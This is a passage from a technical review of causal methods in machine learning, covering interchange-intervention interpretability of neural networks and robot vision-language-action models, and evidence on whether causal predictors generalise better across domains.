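A swap between one pair of inputs can fit more than one hypothesis. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), for which the hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A place that held y + z would give the same result, 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. They therefore require agreement on every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree.

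Real networks don't match the hypothesis exactly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, x, y and z, perfectly. The model kept the numbers separate up to layer 4 and had the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that it adds x and y first fitted better than those starting with either of the other pairs, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But no hypothesis in which the model adds two numbers and then the third fitted the results of all the swaps.

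The only explanation that agreed perfectly at every layer was that some part of the network carries whatever determines the total. This is true of any network that adds correctly, so it explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much an explanation claims and how often it is right, which they improved by using different explanations for different inputs. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one combination of explanations agreed perfectly on 88% of the inputs, while each explanation in it covered less than half. However, they assigned inputs to explanations after seeing which swaps worked, which makes agreement easier to achieve.

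### What can go wrong with a swap

Patching may put a network into a state that would never occur naturally, in which case its response would reveal little about how the network normally works. Swapping in values from a real run helps because some input produces each of those values, whereas setting values to zero may introduce values that no input produces. But even a swap can create an unnatural combination, such as a layer in which one part reflects an apple instruction and another reflects a banana instruction. A surprising response to such a state needs support from another kind of experiment, such as MolmoBot's retraining.

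Components can also compensate for each other. Suppose the arm goes for the banana if at least one of two components detects the word "banana". In a banana run, resetting either component to its apple values doesn't change where the arm goes, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Resetting both sends the arm to the apple. Testing combinations solves this problem in principle, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional component.

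### Can any explanation be made to fit?

The most serious objection concerns how researchers match a network's values to the variables of a causal model. Networks rarely store a variable in a single neuron. The variable may correspond to the sum of two neurons' values, or to a more complicated function of hundreds, so researchers train a mapping to find it.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough and solves the task. Roughly, if a layer's values identify the input, a complicated mapping can recover x, y and z from them, calculate x + y itself and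 treat the result as the network's intermediate step. It can then translate a swap into whichever internal state produces the required output. The same method works for y + z, so both hypotheses fit perfectly.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues achieved 100% agreement between a simple algorithm for this task and untrained language models with random weights.

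Two restrictions make the method informative again. The first is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the space of values but cannot do much calculation. With a linear mapping, agreement was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. The second is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complicated mapping failed.

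Neither restriction fully solves the problem. Nobody has proved that networks store everything linearly, and some small networks are known not to, so a failed linear search does not prove that a variable is absent. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network answered correctly, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task.

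Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and grant that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it. But they argue that not every such match is an explanation, because a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child might judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, then compare the two answers by a general rule. That rule should also work when arrows replace the faces. They add that the robust-agents theorem of Richens and Everitt has a similar gap, because it does not limit how complicated it may be to recover the causal model.

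This reply seems right, but it means that researchers need more than a high score on swaps. Their explanation must also yield predictions that could fail.

### From words and pixels to a location

Swann and colleagues tested a causal model of how a robot chooses where to reach. In the model, the layout of the scene and the requested object determine the target location. In the original run, the apple is on the left and the instruction asks for it, so the arm goes left. They patched in values from three other runs. The table shows where the arm should then go, depending on what the patched values represent.

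| Run that supplies the values | Layout | Requested object | Target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, asks for the banana | Right | Right | Left |
| Same scene, asks for the banana | Left | Right | Right |
| Objects swapped, asks for the apple | Right | Left | Right |

At the connections to the action expert, values from the first run in the table had almost no effect (E was at most 0.022), while values from the other two runs had large effects. This matches the column for the target location. The same result could occur if the connections carried the layout and the request separately and the action expert combined them. To test this, the researchers patched the image, the noun or the text on its own at those layers. Values from the first run still had almost no effect, which rules out that alternative.

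In earlier layers, the noun encoded the requested object and the image encoded the layout. The target location appeared in later layers, sometimes in unexpected places. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching only the noun, the full stop after the instruction and two later occurrences of "the" preserved 89% of the effect of patching all the text.

These experiments cover 13 pairs of objects in two positions, and only the first moment of each task. The adapted and retrained models completed whole tasks, so the same connections probably matter later too, but nobody has mapped what information those connections carry while the robot is grasping something.

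### Why the arm goes to the old place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues also used internal experiments to investigate why, when an object has been moved, π0.5 usually reaches for where it used to be. Inside the model, the object's name drew attention to its new position in the image. π0.5 may have had this information without using it, or something else may have overridden it.

The instruction can reach the action part of π0.5 by two routes. In one, which Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, the part of the network that processes the image receives the instruction, and the action part then uses the processed image. In the other, the action part receives the instruction directly. They blocked each route in 200 trials with moved objects and counted how often the gripper first closed on the correct object, excluding reaches to places that were familiar from other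 tasks.

| Blocked route | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 of 200 |
| Direct pathway | 64 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 |

So π0.5 uses its visual input, but the direct pathway often pulls the arm back to the old place. The increase to 64 is stronger evidence than the fall to zero. Blocking a pathway puts the network in a state that did not occur in training, so general damage could explain the fall, but damage seldom makes a robot more accurate.

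π0 fails in the same way for a different reason. Its attention did not follow the moved object, and blocking either pathway never sent the arm there. Two robots can therefore make the same mistake and need different remedies, which nobody could tell from watching them.

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a correction, Pathway-Separated Guidance. At each planning step, they measure how much each pathway changes the model's planned velocity v, then strengthen one effect and remove the other:

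corrected velocity = v + 5 × grounding effect − direct effect.

Suppose positive velocities point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. The model plans a velocity of −1. Without the grounding pathway it would plan −1.4, so the grounding effect is 0.4. Without the direct pathway it would plan 0.2, so the direct effect is −1.2. The correction adds five times the grounding effect and subtracts the direct effect, giving −1 + 5 × 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.2, which is towards the object. Counterfactual Action Guidance strengthens the effect of the whole instruction instead. If the two effects add up, the model would plan −0.2 with no instruction, and guidance with a weight of 1.5 gives −0.2 + 1.5 × (−0.8) = −1.4, which is further in the wrong direction.

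The table shows task success in simulation for π0.5, using the version of Counterfactual Action Guidance that needs no training.

| Correction | Objects moved | New request, same scene | LIBERO-CF | Original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 29.6% | 12.3% | 96.7% |
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | 29.6% | 32.1% | 17.9% | 87.7% |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | 44.7% | 34.3% | 18.2% | 95.2% |

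The gain is largest for moved objects, the problem diagnosed in the experiments. On LIBERO-CF, where the instruction changes, the two corrections perform about equally well. Pathway-Separated Guidance lowered the success rate from 85.8% to 82.5% on the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus.

The correction works only where the model can already find the object. With it, π0.5 reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little of the model's attention to the right object. When an object had moved more than 30 centimetres, the corrected arm reached it half the time but completed only 13% of the tasks. The researchers chose the strength of the correction using some of the starting positions they later tested on, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

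### Steering a robot from the inside

Other researchers change a robot's behaviour by adjusting internal features directly. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, related activity inside robot models to words in the models' vocabulary and found directions that correspond to speed and to ways of moving. By adjusting these while the robot was running, they changed its behaviour without retraining it or giving it rewards. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a more permanent change, which uses a few demonstrations to find the attention heads that matter for a task and retrains only those. (An attention head is a small unit that determines which parts of the input influence which others.)

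Steering shows that a feature can control behaviour, but not that it normally does, since a strong enough push may work through a route that the network rarely uses otherwise. Researchers can test whether the feature normally matters by blocking it during ordinary tasks and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### What a safety argument can use

Suppose a developer wants to assure a customer that a robot will follow its instructions when someone rearranges the kitchen. Internal experiments can support a causal claim about the model, such as "in these scenes, the direct pathway draws the arm to the old place", and they are better evidence than the model's own explanation. But the claim covers only the inputs tested. Even zero failures in 200 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%, and Zhang and colleagues' 200 trials covered only five tasks.

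Claims that a component does not matter need particular care. In the original scenes, both of π0.5's pathways led to the same place, so with the direct pathway blocked it still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. Only moving the objects revealed the conflict between the pathways. A developer who tested only the original scenes would have concluded that the direct pathway was almost irrelevant.

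To extend a claim to new kitchens, the developer has to use the explanation to predict what the robot will do there, including where it will fail, and then test those predictions in trials. Further training can change the mechanism, so the developer would have to repeat the internal experiments after each update.

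## Do causal methods improve robustness beyond their own benchmarks?

Developers of a causal method usually choose its tests, and sometimes the methods it is compared with. The CofactVLA comparison, for instance, left out the model that CofactVLA modifies. Independent comparisons are more informative. The largest ones cover image classifiers and models that use tables of personal data, because researchers can run thousands of these models under the same conditions. In most of these comparisons, causal methods have not beaten ordinary training. Whether this contradicts the theory depends on what the theory guarantees.

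### A guarantee about the worst case

The promise concerns a predictor that uses only the direct causes of its target. Suppose a shift changes those causes, or any other variables, but leaves alone the mechanism that produces the target from its causes. A given combination of causes then still leads to the same average outcome, so the prediction keeps its meaning. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate the standard result. For squared error, it is

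causal predictor = the f that minimises max E[(Y − f(X))²],

where the maximum is over all interventions on the inputs, however large. The inputs must include all the direct causes. The result does not promise the lowest error on average, or in any particular new environment.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states as a theorem that causal features are enough for robustness however the environments vary, while ordinary training fails if its data contain any spurious correlations. But "fails" here means failing in at least one possible environment, which may never occur.

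Kostin and colleagues give an example, based on their skin-cancer case, that lets us calculate the loss of accuracy that comes with this guarantee. The target Y is the sum of two causes and some noise. Each of two symptoms equals Y plus separate noise, and every noise term has a variance of 1. The best predictor from all four variables is their sum divided by 3. Suppose that in a new population both causes are higher by t, and the first symptom averages t more than Y. The prediction is then too high by t/3 on average, and its expected squared error is 1/3 + t²/9.

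| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The causes and the unaffected symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four variables | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The predictor that uses all four inputs has lower error than the one that uses only the causes until the shift t reaches about 2.4, which is large when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Beyond that, the four-input predictor's error grows without limit as t increases.

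### Finding stable predictors by comparing environments

Developers rarely know the causes, so several methods try to find them by comparing training environments. Suppose one hospital puts metal tokens mostly on northern scans, as in the earlier example, and another puts them on scans at random. Among scans with a token, 74% show pneumonia at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so no single rule based on tokens is best for both. A rule based on region is best for both, because 80% of northern scans and 20% of other scans show pneumonia at each hospital.

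Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, tests every set of inputs this way and keeps the inputs common to all the sets that pass. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from 2019, extends the idea to images and other data without ready-made variables. It learns a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. In practice, developers add a penalty to the training error that grows as the representation and classifier depart from this condition.

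The example with two causes and two symptoms shows why IRM can fail with too few training environments, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Suppose the developer has data from two populations that differ only in the first cause. The predictor that uses all four variables is then the best one in both, so IRM does not rule it out, although its error may be unlimited in a third population. Invariant causal prediction does no better, because every set that contains the first cause passes its test, and that cause is the only input these sets all share. A predictor based on that cause alone has an error of 2 + t² because it does not account for the shift in the second cause. The developer would need a training population in which the unstable symptom arises differently.

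### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments. Both had worked on the original IRM paper. Their test suite, DomainBed, had seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each collection, they trained on all the domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain, training 45,900 networks in total.

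Ordinary training averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. The best specialised method, which matches simple statistics of the features across domains, reached 67.2%. IRM had a large advantage in only one case:

| Method | All seven collections | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

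Colored MNIST, which comes from the IRM paper, consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue to the label. IRM did much better than ordinary training on it, but only when the researchers used examples from the test domain to choose its settings, which a developer facing an unknown shift cannot do. Even when they chose every method's settings that way, IRM's average over the other six collections was about 1.8 points below that of ordinary training.

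The ordinary training did make some causal assumptions. It used a larger network than most earlier studies and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way of removing features, since a model that sees each object in many colours learns to ignore colour. Choosing the changes requires knowing which features are irrelevant. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that recolouring is harmless for most objects but would change the meaning of a traffic light. The ordinary training that won on DomainBed would therefore count as an implicit causal method under the broad definition.

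Later results on five of the collections look similar. Vuong and colleagues report 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 64.6% for their own method. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, reached 66.9%, and adding IRM to it lowered the score to 65.4%. Vuong and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that a model must keep all the stable features, and that methods that make it ignore unstable features can also make it lose stable ones. When they strengthened a penalty that makes the model discard information, accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

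Their own method combines well with SWAD, reaching 67.9%. They write that even without SWAD it beats all the baselines on every collection, but their table shows it behind several baselines on two of the five.

### Sixteen tasks with named causes

A method that searches for causes may fail because it does not find them. Nastl and Hardt therefore selected the causes by hand, using published research and, for the intensive-care tasks, a medical practitioner's advice. They used 16 prediction tasks with real differences between the training and test groups. For each task, they labelled the inputs as follows:

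- An input is "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it.
- An input is "arguably causal" if it meets that standard, if the influence may run both ways, or if an effect is plausible but uncertain.
- An input is "anti-causal" if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal inputs are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The table shows how the groups differed in six of the tasks and how many inputs each selection had.

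| Task | Tested on | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The American South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Solving a school problem | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

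They trained 42,000 models with up to 23 learning methods, choosing each model by its accuracy on the training groups. In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy on both the training groups and new groups, within the margin of error. Models limited to the arguably causal inputs came next. In seven tasks, models limited to the causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer.

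Nastl and Hardt present effect sizes mainly in charts, and the sizes vary greatly by task. For diabetes and for unemployment, all the results on new groups fall within about one percentage point of each other, including those of a model that always gives the most common answer. The range is about two points for hospital deaths and close to 20 for income.

In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between familiar and new groups when models used all the inputs than when they used only the causal ones. Accuracy fell less with the causal inputs only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted the most common answer. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, although anti-causal inputs alone did no better on familiar groups than predicting the most common answer.

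In the eight tasks with enough training groups, IRM and four similar specialised methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs. Programs that infer causes from data usually found none. One listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether mistakes in their labels could explain the result. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random selections of inputs per task in 14 tasks. A smaller selection beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would solve a problem. Every selection that did so left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, and Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for why removing it helped.

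### How the two can both be right

Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the theory but suggest that its assumptions seldom hold in data like these. Several of those assumptions could have failed.

The shifts may have been too mild for the causal inputs to do best. Moving from other American regions to New England does not reverse the link between occupation and income, and in the paper's simulations the causal inputs did best only when the shift was strong. The paper also notes that if two groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of each outcome in both groups, then the best prediction for each person is the same in both. A good model that uses all the inputs then needs no protection against the shift.

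The causal selections may also have omitted real causes. The four inputs for income are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education affects income but is left out because income can also affect education. The checks with single inputs cannot correct for several omissions at once. The arguably causal set is a fairer test of the idea. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using it lost about as much accuracy as models using the full set, so it made little difference to stability.

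Non-causal inputs can remain informative, as the unaffected symptom does in the skin-cancer example. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on intensive-care patients aged up to 75 and tested it on older patients. The model with only causal variables predicted well, but a fuller version, which apparently added non-causal ones, predicted better.

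Finally, the causal mechanism itself may change. Smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. No choice of inputs protects against such a change, as the readmission simulation showed when the hospital's own effect changed.

The study also tested each task on one held-out set, which is weak evidence about the worst case. The worst case matters more when people act on the predictions. Nastl and Hardt describe a model from the 1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Doctors hoped to use it to decide which patients could safely stay at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to send them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low, so the model's own use would have caused a large distribution shift.

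### When a few labelled examples are available

A developer often has a little labelled data from the new environment and can use it to choose between a causal predictor and an ordinary one. In June 2026, Kostin and colleagues worked out how much data this takes in linear regression. The developer trains several candidate predictors on plentiful old data, each with a different set of inputs. If the best candidate is accurate enough, n labelled examples suffice to identify it when its error is lower than every other candidate's by more than roughly

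log(number of candidates) / n.

With two candidates and 100 examples, the threshold is 0.693/100, or about 0.007, ignoring constants. At t = 1, the predictor that uses all four variables has an error of 0.444, and the one that uses the causes and the unaffected symptom has an error of 0.5. The gap of 0.056 is eight times the threshold, so 100 examples are enough to tell the two predictors apart. At t = 1.2, the errors are 0.493 and 0.5, and the gap is just below the threshold. Kostin and colleagues proved that, with two candidates, no method can reliably avoid a loss comparable to the gap when the gap is this small. But choosing the worse predictor then adds only about 0.007 to the error.

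Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidates. Without it, the developer has to consider all 16 subsets of the four variables, and the threshold rises to 0.028. The theorem does not depend on why a candidate is on the list, so a good guess with no causal basis would work equally well.

In simulations with four or eight labelled examples, knowing the graph helped mainly when the shift was moderate, where longer lists of candidates led to more mistakes, especially with four examples. It made little difference when the shift was small, because the ordinary predictor was clearly the best, or when the shift was very large, because the bad candidates were so inaccurate that a few examples were enough to rule them out.

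The developer could also ignore the old data and train on the new examples alone. With four variables and 100 examples, this would give an error of about 0.35, lower than that of either candidate at t = 1. Causal knowledge is more useful when there are many variables. To come within 0.01 of the best possible error with 20 variables, ordinary regression needs on the order of 20/0.01 = 2,000 labelled examples. With a good enough candidate on the list and clear gaps, the method of Kostin and colleagues needs only on the order of 20 × log 20, or about 60. Both figures ignore constants, which could be large.

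They also tried the method on recordings from a laboratory light tunnel and on the activity of ten genes. For the genes, no set of inputs passed the invariance test, so the researchers used all 512 possible sets. The gene experiment therefore tests how they choose between predictors, but not the value of causal knowledge.

### A recent success with images

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, report much larger gains than the earlier studies. They divide a network's internal representation of an image into segments and test each in two ways. First they replace the segment with one from other images and check whether a correct answer becomes wrong. Then they keep the segment, replace everything else, and check whether the answer stays correct. They select the few segments that do best on both tests in every training domain and train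 a new classifier on them.

On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on two of the styles and tested on the other two.

| Method | PACS, average | Altered digits, average | Inverted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.5% | 57.9% | 9.8% |
| IRM | 80.6% | 72.2% | 38.3% |
| Best other method | 85.7% | 73.0% | 41.6% |
| Cheng and Li | 91.4% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

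The paper measures its gains on digits using its own alterations, such as swapping black and white. PACS is an independent benchmark, so the eight-point gain there is better evidence. The paper reports that its method did best on all six pairs of styles, but another method did better on one of them. It gives no margins of error and doesn't compare the method with a version that keeps the same number of randomly chosen segments. That comparison would show whether the causal scores matter or whether a smaller representation is enough.

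The scores also measure what affects the classifier's answer, whether or not it causes anything in the world. If a classifier relies on the metal token, replacing the segment that encodes the token will worsen its answers, and keeping only that segment will preserve many of them. The token would therefore score well unless its link with the disease differed between the training hospitals. IRM has the same limitation because it also depends on varied training environments.

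### From tables to large models

None of these comparisons tested a vision-language-action model or a language-model agent, and a developer cannot remove non-causal features from a photograph as easily as columns from a table. The shifts in the tabular tasks were also less extreme than in the robot tests with swapped camera angles, where the cue that had identified the right task pointed to the wrong one. The tabular results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a shortcut reverses, which is where causal methods have an advantage in theory. The robust-agents theorem does not answer the question either, because it concerns agents that cope with every intervention.

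The problem of having too few environments carries over more directly. A large model may have seen billions of images, but its developers often fine-tune it on a few scenes, and comparing those scenes cannot reveal a cue that is the same in all of them. Researchers also still choose settings using the test shift, the practice that gave IRM its advantage on Colored MNIST. Gerigk and colleagues partly did this with their task scrubbing.

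Some direct evidence comes from language models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compared internal features as predictors of whether a model's answer would be correct on unfamiliar inputs. The features that the model used to produce its answers were the most reliable predictors. This supports using causal experiments to forecast failures, but forecasting them does not make the model more robust.

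### What a fair test would look like

A convincing test would separate the causal content of a method from everything that comes with it. For a robot model, researchers could train four versions with the same data budget, computing time and effort on tuning:

| Version | What it shows by comparison |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Whether the method helps at all |
| The method without its causal content, such as equally many edits chosen at random | How much comes from extra variety or training |
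| The method with a deliberately wrong causal graph | How much comes from having any structure |
| The method with the correct graph | How much comes from correct causal knowledge |

Suppose the versions succeed in 60%, 66%, 65% and 72% of trials. The method's gain is 12 points, but only about half of it depends on correct causal knowledge. With 400 trials per version, the margin of error on each difference would be about six points, so the researchers could not be confident that even that half was real. With 2,000 trials, the margin would be about three points.

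The wrong graph should have as many arrows as the correct one, so that the models are equally complex. It should also be wrong about something that the test changes. A mistake about the colour of the table is irrelevant if the test never changes the table.

People outside the project should choose the shifts and fix them before training begins. They should include mild and severe versions of each shift, since the ranking of causal and ordinary predictors can depend on its size. They should also include some trials with no shift, to measure how much performance the causal method loses when conditions stay the same. The results should report the worst case as well as the average, because the theoretical guarantees concern the worst case. The developers must choose all their settings without access to the test shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with its own rule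 for choosing settings, and that researchers label any result that used the test domain to choose them.

The budget should also include the time spent drawing the causal graph. If an expert spends two days on it, the ordinary version should get two more days of demonstrations.

InfluenceField and Perturbot already use parts of this design. InfluenceField includes a control trained on wrong outcomes, and Perturbot includes one with misplaced distracting objects. Correct causal information did better than the control in both studies, but each method's developers also chose the tests.
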